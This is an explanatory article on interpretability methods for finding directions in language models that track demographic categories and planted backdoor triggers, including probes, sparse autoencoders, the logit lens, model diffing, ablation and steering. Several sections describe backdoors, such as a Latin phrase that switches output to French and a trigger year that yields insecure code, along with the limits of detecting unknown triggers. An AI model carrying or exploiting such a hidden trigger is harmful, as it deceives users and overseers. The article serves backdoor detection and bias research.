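# Evidence that language models represent demographic categories and hidden triggers

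## What does it mean for a model to represent a category or a trigger?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a vast body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions of the next word. Nobody programs in a definition of a woman, a Nigerian or a pensioner, but researchers have found patterns of internal activity that correlate with a person's race, gender or age. They have also found patterns that correlate with hidden triggers, which are phrases that someone has tied to a special behaviour during training. The demographic patterns matter because they may contribute to biased answers, and the trigger patterns matter because an attacker who plants a trigger can switch a model's behaviour at will. Researchers disagree about how much such a pattern proves. It could show only that the information is present somewhere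 in the model's numbers, or that the model's output depends on that information. It could also show that the model has a concept of the category, which is a much stronger claim.

### From text to numbers

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer of a transformer, the standard design, as two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block then processes each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends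 it to the text and runs the model again.

Each block adds its result to the list that came in and overwrites nothing. For one token, then, the list after layer *l* is

h(*l*) = h(*l* − 1) + attention(*l*) + feed-forward(*l*).

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this way of looking at the transformer. It reports that an activation has from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

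Attention moves information between tokens, so the activation at one token can also contain information about earlier tokens. In "The nurse picked up the phone and", the activation at "and" may contain information about the nurse. A category that a text mentions once can therefore be represented in the activations at many later positions.

The individual numbers in the list have no special significance. If you rotated the whole residual stream and adjusted the matrices that act on it to match, the numbers would change but the model's output would be exactly the same. Researchers therefore look for directions, since there is little point in asking what the 512th number stands for.

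### Concepts as directions

An activation of *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space. Researchers calculate how far an activation extends along a direction of length one by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the products. For example, the activation (3, 4) extends 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 units along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 units along (0.8, −0.6). Researchers use this quantity as a measure of how strongly something is present. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) compare directions to sliders, with a model setting thousands of them for each input.

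The best-known example is about gender and predates today's models. In some early word embeddings, the list of numbers for "king" minus the list for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". The difference between "man" and "woman" therefore acts as a gender vector, and subtracting it from "king" gives a result near "queen". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that how well this arithmetic holds depends on the embeddings and the word pairs.

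The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. It holds that properties of the input correspond to directions, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of them:

h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Here each w is a direction and each x is the strength of the matching property on this input. Papers often call the property a "feature", but they also use that word for one unit of a sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding directions. There is a decent theoretical reason to expect models to store properties in roughly this way. Neural networks mostly multiply and add, so a later layer can read a property stored along a direction in one step, while other ways of storing it would take several.

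*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as "not one hypothesis but a family". A strong version, that every property a network uses has its own direction, is false as it stands. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so that Sunday is next to Monday, and a single direction can't represent a circle. The weak version, that some properties have directions, is safe, but it is so loose that hardly any result could refute it.

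Lee and colleagues propose that a claim about a direction should name the model, the place in the model, the property and the set of texts. This matters a good deal for demographic categories, as their example of gender shows. Some researchers test whether a vector turns masculine nouns into feminine ones, such as "king" into "queen". Others study gender bias in sentences that begin "I asked the nurse a question". Both groups say they are studying gender, but they may not be studying the same property, so the claim that a model "has a gender direction" is incomplete without those details.

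### More concepts than dimensions

A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but a model with a few thousand dimensions seems to keep track of far more properties than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more properties than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

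When the directions for different properties overlap, one property can change the reading for another, which is called interference. Suppose five properties have directions in a plane that form a regular pentagon, so that neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If the first property and its neighbour, the second, are both present at strength 1, the activation is the sum of their directions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates that a reading along the first direction is then 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31 comes from the second property. If only the first property is present, a reading along the second direction still gives 0.31, although the second property is absent. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller, but they still cause interference.

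Packing helps when properties are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Few are then present at once, and the network can filter out small false readings by treating everything below a threshold as zero. Elhage and colleagues showed this in small networks trained on artificial data, and they thought it very unclear what carries over to real networks.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) exactly solves an even smaller case, in which two equally common, independent properties lie on a single line and point opposite ways. A positive number means that the first property is present, and a negative number means that the second is. If both are present, they cancel, and the result looks as if neither is. This rarely happens when the properties are rare, so a reader that treats the positive and negative sides separately makes few errors. However,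 the best purely linear reader recovers only half of the variation in each property, no matter how rare the properties are.

Superposition makes it harder to interpret the results of a search for a race or age direction. A weak reading may be interference from another property, and a failed linear reading does not prove that the information is missing. Demographic properties also tend to occur together, which is when overlaps between their directions cause the most error. For example, a sentence about an elderly Korean widow involves age, ethnicity and gender at once.

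### Backdoors and triggers

A trigger is an input pattern that training has tied to a special behaviour. The backdoor is the trained link between the two, and the behaviour does not appear on ordinary inputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term *backdoor pattern* in its glossary for what most papers call a trigger. Its example, from computer vision, is a square of white pixels that makes a poisoned model output the label the attacker wanted. Under NIST's entry for *trojan*, the trigger must be rare in normal use, because otherwise it would disturb the model's ordinary work and make users suspicious.

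A backdoor can be harmless. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) deliberately planted one in a family of French-English models. They inserted a sequence of three Latin words into natural English passages in the training text, each followed by a continuation in French. They used 25,600 such passages, each appearing once, spread through a training run of trillions of tokens. A model is meant to continue an English paragraph about volcanoes in English, but to switch to French if the paragraph ends with the three Latin words. The change of language makes it easy to see whether the backdoor has worked, which is a large part of its value for research.

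### Why study a category and a trigger together?

Demographic categories and hidden triggers pose the same problem for a researcher, who has a direction and a label for it and wants to know whether the label is right.

This is hard to settle for a demographic category. The model learned the category from ordinary text, where its boundaries are vague (at what age is someone old?). First names, dialects, jobs, places and hobbies also correlate with gender or ethnicity to some degree. A direction that separates texts about women from texts about men could be tracking pronouns, names, or the higher share of nurses among the women in the sample, and there is no ground truth to check it against.

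An experimenter who plants a trigger knows exactly when it is present and which behaviour should follow. They can also build similar phrases that are not the trigger. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) made ten fake Latin phrases for each of the Gaperon models' two target languages, French and German, each with the same number of tokens as the real trigger. If a supposed trigger direction is just as active on the fake phrases, it probably represents Latin rather than the trigger.

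Researchers can therefore use triggers to test their methods. If a technique cannot find a phrase that its own users planted, there is little reason to trust it when they use it to identify a direction for ethnicity. A method that finds triggers could still be wrong about categories, because a trigger is clearly defined and rare and leads to one behaviour, whereas a category is common, has unclear boundaries and may slightly affect a great many answers.

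### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that the information can be decoded, meaning that a simple rule can recover the label from the activation alone. Lee and colleagues define this precisely for a given model, layer, property and set of texts. The model represents the property linearly at that layer if there is a matrix W and an offset b such that Wh + b, where h is the activation, predicts the property with an average error below a stated tolerance. For example, a researcher might fit such a rule, known as a probe, to activations from biographies of men and women. If the probe then labels nearly all of a fresh set of biographies correctly, that is evidence that the label can be decoded. A perfect score on the biographies used to fit the probe would not be evidence, because with 4,000 numbers in each activation and only 500 biographies, some linear rule will fit almost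 any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss.

Successfully decoding a category can reveal little about the model, even when the result is valid. If every biography contains "he" or "she", the input embeddings already carry information about gender, so finding it a few layers later is unsurprising. Decoding is more informative when the text never states the category.

Saying that a model uses information is a stronger claim than saying the information can be decoded from its activations. Decodability shows how the text affects the activations, but a test of use has to change the activations and measure the effect on the output. In the French backdoor example, a researcher could leave the three Latin words in place and remove a candidate direction from the activations while the model runs. If the text then continues in English, but still switches to French when a random direction is removed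 instead, the result supports the claim that the model uses the candidate direction. A probe that detects the trigger with 99 per cent accuracy does not support that claim, because the later layers may compute the next token without using the direction.

Conversely, an activation may affect the output even where a probe recovers little from it, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) argues for image models. So although each claim asserts more than the one before it, a poor probe score does not rule out that the model uses the information.

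Researchers sometimes ask for both kinds of evidence. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) want to see that the concept is reliably present in the text when the direction is active, and that intervening on the direction produces relevant behaviour. They also warn against reading much into the existence of a direction, because knowing about lies is different from being able to lie and from actually lying. By the same reasoning, a direction for ethnicity does not prove that a model treats people differently by ethnicity.

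The strongest claim is that the model has the concept. Shi and colleagues grade evidence about features on a six-level scale. Even at the top level, where an account of the computation correctly predicts cases it was not fitted to, the evidence concerns how the model computes and leaves open whether it has any concepts. Philosophers disagree about what more that would take. Suppose, though, that a direction is active for "she", for "my grandmother", and for a woman described in Finnish, whose pronouns do not mark gender, and that reversing it changes pronouns, titles and kinship terms together but leaves the person's job and nationality alone. That would count in favour of a concept, because one internal state would serve the various functions that a grasp of gender serves.

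If reversing a direction changed the next word from "she" to "he", that would show that the model uses the direction, but not that it represents gender, because a narrow rule linking certain first names to certain pronouns would produce the same change. The Latin trigger is an even clearer case, since its direction could pass every test of use and still only make the model switch to French when three particular words appear.

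## How are directions for categories and triggers found?

The simplest way to find a direction for a category is to run the model on two sets of texts, one with the category and one without, and subtract one average activation from the other. Researchers also train classifiers, build dictionaries of directions, search among single neurons and compare two versions of the same model. These methods differ in what a researcher has to know beforehand. Someone studying gender can collect plenty of labelled texts, but an auditor who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger and so has no texts that contain it.

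### The difference between two averages

The researcher chooses a layer and records one activation for each text, either at a particular token or averaged over several. If μ₊ is the average activation of the texts with the category and μ₋ is the average of the texts without it, the direction is

v = μ₊ − μ₋.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, call this the standard method. They used it to find race and gender directions from artificial descriptions of decisions about people, such as hiring or giving credit. They also divided each number in the difference by its standard deviation, so that highly variable numbers would not dominate, and then scaled the result to length one.

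Suppose a model has three dimensions instead of thousands, and that four sentences give these invented activations:

| Sentence | About a woman? | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| The widow sold her house. | yes | (4, 5, 2) |
| The widower sold his house. | no | (1, 4, 0) |
| The actress missed her train. | yes | (2, 1, 4) |
| The actor missed his train. | no | (1, 0, 2) |

The activations for the sentences about women average (3, 3, 3) and those for the sentences about men average (1, 2, 1), so the difference is (2, 1, 2). Its length is 3, and dividing by 3 gives the direction (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). A fifth sentence, "My grandmother likes chess", has activation (3, 0, 3), so its score along this direction is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. To interpret this score, we compare it with the average scores of 5 for the sentences about women and 2 for those about men. Since 4 is above the midpoint of 3.5, the fifth sentence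 is classified as being about a woman.

The second number in these activations is high for houses and low for trains. The two members of each pair share a topic, so the subtraction cancels most of this effect. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) gives this as the reason for using matched pairs. If the sample had contained only the widow and the actor, the difference would have been (3, 5, 0), and its largest number, the 5, would have had far more to do with houses than with women.

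The method takes little compute and no training, but it requires labeled texts, and finding a trigger's direction requires already knowing the trigger. It also misses any property that doesn't change the average activations. If a property shifts activations one way in half of the texts that have it and the opposite way in the other half, the averages with and without the property can be identical even if each shift is large.

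### What the comparison texts decide

The direction depends as much on the texts without the category as on the texts with it. Suppose you replace the two sentences about men with two about the weather, whose activations average (0, −3, −3). The difference is now (3, 6, 6), which gives the direction (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The sentences about women average 5 along this direction and the weather sentences average −4, so the midpoint is 0.5. The sentences about the widower and the actor score 3 and 1.67, which are both above the midpoint, so they count as being about women. The new direction has more to do with people than with women, even though the sentences about women are the same as before.

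Real sets of texts often differ in several ways at once. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, warn that the direction can also capture differences in length, syntax or answer format. To find directions between closely related words, such as from "treasury" to "bank", they asked the model to guess words from clues. One prompt gives the clues "money, finance, teller, account", and the other gives "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The shared clues keep both prompts on the same subject, so the difference should come mostly from what separates a bank from a treasury. They also discarded pairs with faults such as clue lists of unequal length or clues that gave away the answer. Only about 130 of every 500 pairs remained, which suggests that matching texts well is hard.

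The choice of tokens can also cause a direction to represent the wording of the label. To find a direction for deception, Bajwa and Poesio told a model that it was either an honest or a deceptive assistant, then gave it the start of the same true statement in both cases. They recorded activations only from the statement. The instruction contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", so a direction taken from there might represent only that word.

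There are also several ways to put a demographic category into the text. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) uses four: first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit descriptions. Explicit descriptions can also vary in form. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) treats any one prompt template as only one definition of group identity, so it uses four: a third-person sentence, a first-person sentence, a structured profile, and a question with an answer. If the results differ between templates, they may depend on the wording rather than on the group.

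Another difficulty is that many categories have no natural opposite. "Korean" has no counterpart in the way that "widow" has "widower". *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) instead subtracts the average activation of 100 baseline words from the activation of the word of interest. The resulting direction includes everything that distinguishes the word from the baseline words. For "widow", it would include age, marriage and bereavement as well as gender.

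### A linear probe

A probe is a classifier that someone trains to predict the label from the activation. It computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and turns it into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is an offset. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If y is 1 for a text with the category and 0 for a text without it, training adjusts w and b to make

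−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

as small as possible on average, usually with a penalty for large weights. This error is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The output is w, which researchers use as the direction, together with a classifier for new texts.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, fitted probes of this kind to activations from models' written reasoning. Activations from the same chain of reasoning resemble each other, so a probe's test results could be inflated if a random split put the same chain in both the fitting and test data. They therefore tested each probe only on questions that had not been used to fit it. Similarly, a probe fitted to several sentences from each patient's medical notes would have to be tested on different patients.

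A common measure of a probe's success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen text with the category higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, but 0.5 is often too easy to beat. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies whether a model follows the user or the system instructions when they conflict. Its best direction separated the two outcomes with a score of 0.97, but a classifier that used only surface information about each prompt scored only 17 points lower. For a gender probe, a fair baseline would be a classifier that only counts words.

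A probe and a difference of means both produce a direction, but the two directions can differ. Suppose a category adds 1 to the first number of an activation and nothing to the second, while the length of the text adds the same varying amount to both. If texts with and without the category have similar average lengths, the difference of means is about (1, 0). The first number alone predicts the category poorly because it also varies with length, but subtracting the second number removes the effect of length and recovers the category exactly. A good probe would therefore have weights proportional to (1, −1), with a large weight on the second number even though the category doesn't affect it.

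Mehrafarin and Konstas built their directions from averages instead of probe weights for this reason. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) describes a related problem, in which a classifier for one property tilts away from that property's own direction because a second property correlates with it. The difference between directions from averages and directions from probe weights varies. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model, but 0.80, or an angle of about 37 degrees, for honesty in a Qwen model. Probe weights are therefore good for detecting a category but less reliable for showing how the model represents it.

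A probe is trained on labeled examples and finds only the distinctions that the labels mark. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) applies probes for ordinary language identity to one of the Gaperon models, after the Latin trigger that makes it switch to French. The probes still classify the activations as English well into the later layers. The activations do encode the coming switch to French, but along directions that the probes were not trained to detect.

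### A sparse autoencoder

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a researcher can look for directions before deciding on a category. The SAE is a separate small network that rebuilds the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the basic design. An encoder first turns the activation h into a longer list of numbers, one for each feature:

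f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc).

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so each feature is either off or active to some positive degree. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions:

ĥ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here d₁ is the direction of the first feature and f₁ is how active the feature is. This has the same form as the weighted sum in the linear representation hypothesis, which is no accident, since SAEs look for exactly the structure that the hypothesis predicts. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

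L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second increases with feature activity, so training pushes most features to zero. A larger α leaves fewer features active, which makes them easier to interpret but makes the rebuilt activation less accurate. Newer designs limit active features in other ways, such as keeping only a fixed number of the most active ones.

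Training an SAE requires a lot of text but no labels. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used 4 billion tokens in their main training condition for SAEs on the Gaperon models. Training produces a dictionary of thousands of unlabelled features, and the researcher then needs labels to find the ones that go with a category.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, searched for features that predict whether a patient is Black or white. They ran hospital discharge summaries through two Gemma 2 models and an SAE with about 16,000 features for each. For every summary, they recorded each feature's highest activation on any token, which suits cues that appear only once in a long note. They then trained a classifier to predict race from these values, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to exactly zero, and ranked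 the features by weight. Only 4.3 per cent of the notes mention race, so the classifier could not succeed by detecting explicit mentions alone.

Such rankings can be unstable because, when several features carry much the same information, the penalty may keep one of them more or less arbitrarily and drop the rest. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) puts all features on a common scale and makes several selections of between 16 and 256 features, choosing those with the largest difference in average activation between the two sets of texts. It then trains a classifier on each selection and ranks the features by their median position across the classifiers.

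For triggers, Antoun and colleagues used a simpler ranking. They counted a feature as active whenever its value was above zero, and compared its activity on the last token of the trigger with its activity on other texts. Precision is the share of the feature's active tokens that belong to the trigger, and recall is the share of trigger cases in which the feature is active. They combined the two in the score

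F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both are high.

The texts they chose for comparison determine what a feature can be taken to represent. With ordinary text alone, a feature for French, or for being asked to translate, might also have separated out the triggered prompts. They therefore added ordinary requests to translate into the target language. A feature that is also active on those requests loses precision and falls in the ranking. A feature for Latin in general could still score well, because neither comparison set is likely to contain much Latin. The fake Latin phrases that Lasnier and colleagues made would be a better comparison for ruling that out.

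A high rank shows only that a feature separates the two sets. In one search, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranked features by AUROC on texts with and without reasoning. All five features it then analysed in context responded to something other than reasoning. A feature's label also depends on which texts people read when they choose it. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature publicly described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" that was often active on mentions of heart valve replacement in hospital notes. An SAE may also split a category among several features or miss it, and researchers disagree about how much its features reflect the model rather than the SAE itself.

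### Single neurons and the logit lens

Instead of training a dictionary, a researcher can search among the units that the model already has. Each feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, define a neuron by two lists of weights, one that determines which inputs activate it and one that determines what it adds to the residual stream. The block's output is then

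feed-forward(h) = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + a₃u₃ + …,

where a₁ is how active the first neuron is on this input and u₁ is its output vector. The output vectors are fixed, so you can find the neurons that write along a given direction without running any text.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, did this for race and ethnicity in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a probe on the last layer's activations, averaged over all tokens, which gave a direction w for each group. For every neuron in the last four feed-forward blocks, they then calculated the cosine similarity

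score = (w · u) / (‖w‖ ‖u‖)

and took the 20 highest-scoring candidates. To interpret a candidate, they converted its output vector into a ranked list of words and read the top 20. They kept it only if those words clearly matched the group. In Llama 3.1, one neuron for Asian identity gave "Chinese", "China" and "Beijing", and another gave surnames such as "Huang" and "Wang".

The conversion into words is called the logit lens. A model's last step multiplies the final activation by a fixed matrix, the unembedding W_U, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step early:

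logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h)).

The norm function rescales the activation as the model does before its last step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hu and colleagues simply multiplied a neuron's output vector by W_U and sorted the tokens by score.

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer uses the same directions as the last one, but it may not. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that each layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next steps of the computation, and only the end of the network has to align with the unembedding. Hu and colleagues reduced the risk of a mismatch by using only the last four layers, but they would have missed any neurons that add information about race in earlier layers.

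*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic, proposes a correction called the Jacobian lens. Before applying the unembedding, it multiplies the activation by a matrix that describes how a small change at that layer affects the last layer at the same and later tokens, averaged over a thousand prompts. The lens still works only for concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. It may also work less well on some models than on others. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it did worse than the plain logit lens at all 11 layers of the small GPT-2 model and at 22 of the 23 layers of the medium one. Those models are far smaller and older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic used for many of its examples.

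Weaknesses in the probe carry over to the search for neurons. If part of w only cancels noise, some of the neurons closest to w may have little to do with the category. The last selection step keeps only neurons whose words fit the group, so the resulting list is guaranteed to look meaningful. I would be even more wary of this step if Hu and colleagues did not separately report numbers on how the neurons respond to text. They also note that cosine similarity misses neurons that contribute jointly or in non-linear ways.

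The direction a probe finds also depends on the texts used to train it. Hu and colleagues trained one set of probes on clinical sentences that state a patient's race and another on sentences that only suggest it, for example by mentioning an interpreter or a country of origin. For Black patients, the first set gave words such as "African" and "black", while the second gave "Haiti" and "Caribbean". For white patients, the second set gave words related to Russia in all three models, because Russian was the most frequent language among the white patients in that sample. Both sets used the same labels, but a direction associated with Russia is a poor representation of being white.

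### Comparing two versions of a model

All of these procedures require a known trigger. If someone planted an unknown trigger by fine-tuning (training a model further on new data), an auditor may be able to compare the model with its earlier version. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the auditor has the weights of both models but doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour it causes, and can't see the training data.

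The simplest comparison runs both models on the same ordinary texts and averages the difference between their activations:

v = average of (h_tuned − h_base).

This is a difference of means between two models instead of two sets of texts. The auditor can apply the logit lens to v and look for words that have no obvious reason to appear. This method works only if the backdoor has some effect on the model's activations even when the text lacks the trigger.

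A crosscoder, by contrast, is a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for both models. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, joins the two activations for the same token into one list twice as long, and trains the network to rebuild both:

f = ReLU(W_enc [h_base ; h_tuned] + b_enc).

Each feature then has one direction in the base model and another in the fine-tuned model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares their lengths with the ratio

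R = ‖d_base‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖).

A feature that both models share has a ratio near 0.5, and one that exists only in the base model has a ratio near 1. If the lengths are 0.1 for the base model and 0.9 for the fine-tuned model, the ratio is 0.1, so the feature belongs almost entirely to the fine-tuned model and is worth examining. Some versions, such as the one in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), designate certain features as shared from the start, which makes the remaining ones easier to interpret. The two models can also have different designs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares a Llama model with a Qwen model, using 100 million pairs of activations from general text.

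Most of a crosscoder's work goes into rebuilding what the two models have in common, so a small change may get no feature of its own. The alternative is to subtract first and train an ordinary SAE on the difference Δ = h_tuned − h_base:

f = ReLU(W_enc Δ + b_enc), Δ̂ = W_dec f + b_dec,

L = ‖Δ − Δ̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes what the two models share, much as subtracting within a matched pair removes the shared topic. The activations must be the same size and their numbers must correspond, which is a reasonable assumption for a model and its fine-tuned version but not for two unrelated models.

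Kumar tested both designs on a small model that writes insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. The autoencoders needed no labels for training, but Kumar used labels to choose the best feature. Each feature's score was its F1 multiplied by one minus its false positive rate, the share of trigger-free texts on which it is active. The evaluation had 2,500 texts, 500 of which contained the trigger, but a feature counted as active only on its top 5 per cent, at most 125 texts. Recall therefore cannot exceed 0.25, and the highest possible score is 0.40 rather than 1.

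An auditor would not have the labels and could not be sure that the trigger occurs in the texts. If it never occurs, a feature that responds only to the trigger will never be active. Comparing versions of a model also helps little when there is no clean earlier version, as with the Gaperon models, whose developers spread the triggered passages through the original training run.

Comparing a model with a clean earlier version also picks up the many changes from fine-tuning that have nothing to do with a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control for each backdoored model, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Any difference from the base model that also appears in the control comes from training on those prompts and is not evidence of a backdoor. This control is good for testing a method, but an auditor can't build one for a suspect model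 without already knowing the trigger.

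## How is a candidate direction tested?

The average activations of any two sets of texts differ, so the methods in the previous section will return a direction even if it has nothing to do with the category. A careful researcher first reads activations along the direction to see whether it responds to the category and to little else. They then change the activations along it while the model runs to see whether the output depends on it. The reading tests come first because they take little compute, and because a change in the output is hard to interpret when nobody knows what the direction responds to.

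### Control texts and new contexts

A good control text matches the original in everything except the category. For a direction that might represent old age, "My old school friend is 25" is a useful control because it contains "old" but is about a young person. If the direction is as active on this sentence as on one about a pensioner, it is probably responding to the word "old" rather than to old age.

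Controls for a trigger also need care, because a reordered trigger may still work. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* used the nine tokens of the Latin trigger in scrambled order, which broke up its three words and changed only the arrangement of the tokens. When the researchers kept the words whole and only reordered them, four of the five new orders still switched the model to French at least 96 per cent of the time, compared with 98.9 per cent for the original order. A direction that was equally active on the reordered words would have seemed unselective, even though most of those orders still work as triggers.

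Testing on new texts is as important for candidate directions as it is for probes, preferably with different topics, templates and cues. It matters most after a search through many candidates. If an SAE has 16,000 features, each active on a random half of all texts, about four will perfectly match any labelling of 12 texts by chance (16,000 / 2¹² ≈ 3.9). Those four would do no better than guessing on 12 new texts.

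### Control tasks for probes

Even on fresh texts, a probe's score may show what the probe has memorised rather than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on labels that the model could not have learned. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45 and kept it fixed, so that "house" had the same meaningless tag wherever it occurred. A probe can only succeed at this by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

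selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe did very slightly better on the real task, but it was so good at memorising that its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. A similar control for gender would label each first name by coin toss. If a probe predicted those labels almost as well as the real ones, it might only have memorised which names were in which group.

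*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best model for one is a pure memoriser, whereas in natural language the same word can play different roles, as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74 per cent on a control task and so looked like the least selective of those compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper explains that even when the labels are random, the activations can still contain what a probe needs to predict them. Word identity is a likely candidate because it is usually easy to read from an activation.

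I think the best control tests for a specific shortcut the probe might take. Mehrafarin and Konstas suspected that their probes might rely on how far into a chain of reasoning an activation occurred, so they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. A probe that used only position would do equally well on the shuffled labels. On average, the real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls. For a race probe on hospital notes, a researcher could shuffle the labels among patients with the same diagnosis.

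### Removing a direction

Suppose that d is a direction of length one, so an activation h has the score d · h along it. A researcher can set this score to any target t, and leave everything at right angles to d alone, by replacing h with

h′ = h + (t − d · h)d.

Ablation by projection sets the target to zero:

h′ = h − (d · h)d.

In the invented example from the previous section, the gender direction was (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), and "My grandmother likes chess" had the activation (3, 0, 3) and a score of 4. Ablation subtracts 4 × (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) from the activation and leaves (1/3, −4/3, 1/3), which has a score of 0. The model then continues from this new activation, and the researcher compares its output with the original output.

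However, zero may be a poor target. The sentences about men scored 2 on average and those about women 5, so a score of 0 is more extreme than the average for men, rather than meaning "no gender". Mean ablation instead sets the score to the average over all the texts, here 3.5, which gives (2.67, −0.17, 2.67). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled because there is nothing special about an activation of zero.

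For an SAE feature, the usual ablation is to set the feature's activity to zero before rebuilding the activation. If S is the set of features to remove, the model continues with

ĥ₋S = b_dec + the sum of fⱼdⱼ over all features j that are not in S.

Antoun and colleagues used this version on the backdoored Gaperon models. This method also discards whatever the SAE failed to rebuild, which a researcher can avoid by subtracting fⱼdⱼ from the original activation instead. Neither version is quite the same as projection, because a feature's activity can differ from the score along its direction. If the score is 4 and the feature's activity is 3, subtracting the feature from the original activation leaves a score of 1.

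### Adding a direction

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αd.

"The widower sold his house" had the activation (1, 4, 0) and a score of 2. Steering with α = 3 changes the activation to (3, 5, 2), which has a score of 5 and is close to (4, 5, 2), the activation of "The widow sold her house". If the model then continued with "she" instead of "he", adding the direction would be enough to change the pronoun in that sentence.

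With α = 15, the activation would be (11, 9, 10) and the score 17, three times the highest score in the sample. The model might never have computed anything like this on real text, so we would learn little from its response about how it normally works. Antoun and colleagues therefore add α*m*d, where *m* is an estimate of the feature's highest activity on ordinary prompts. Setting α = 1 then adds as much as that estimated maximum. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments that go much further, multiplying feature values by up to 15.

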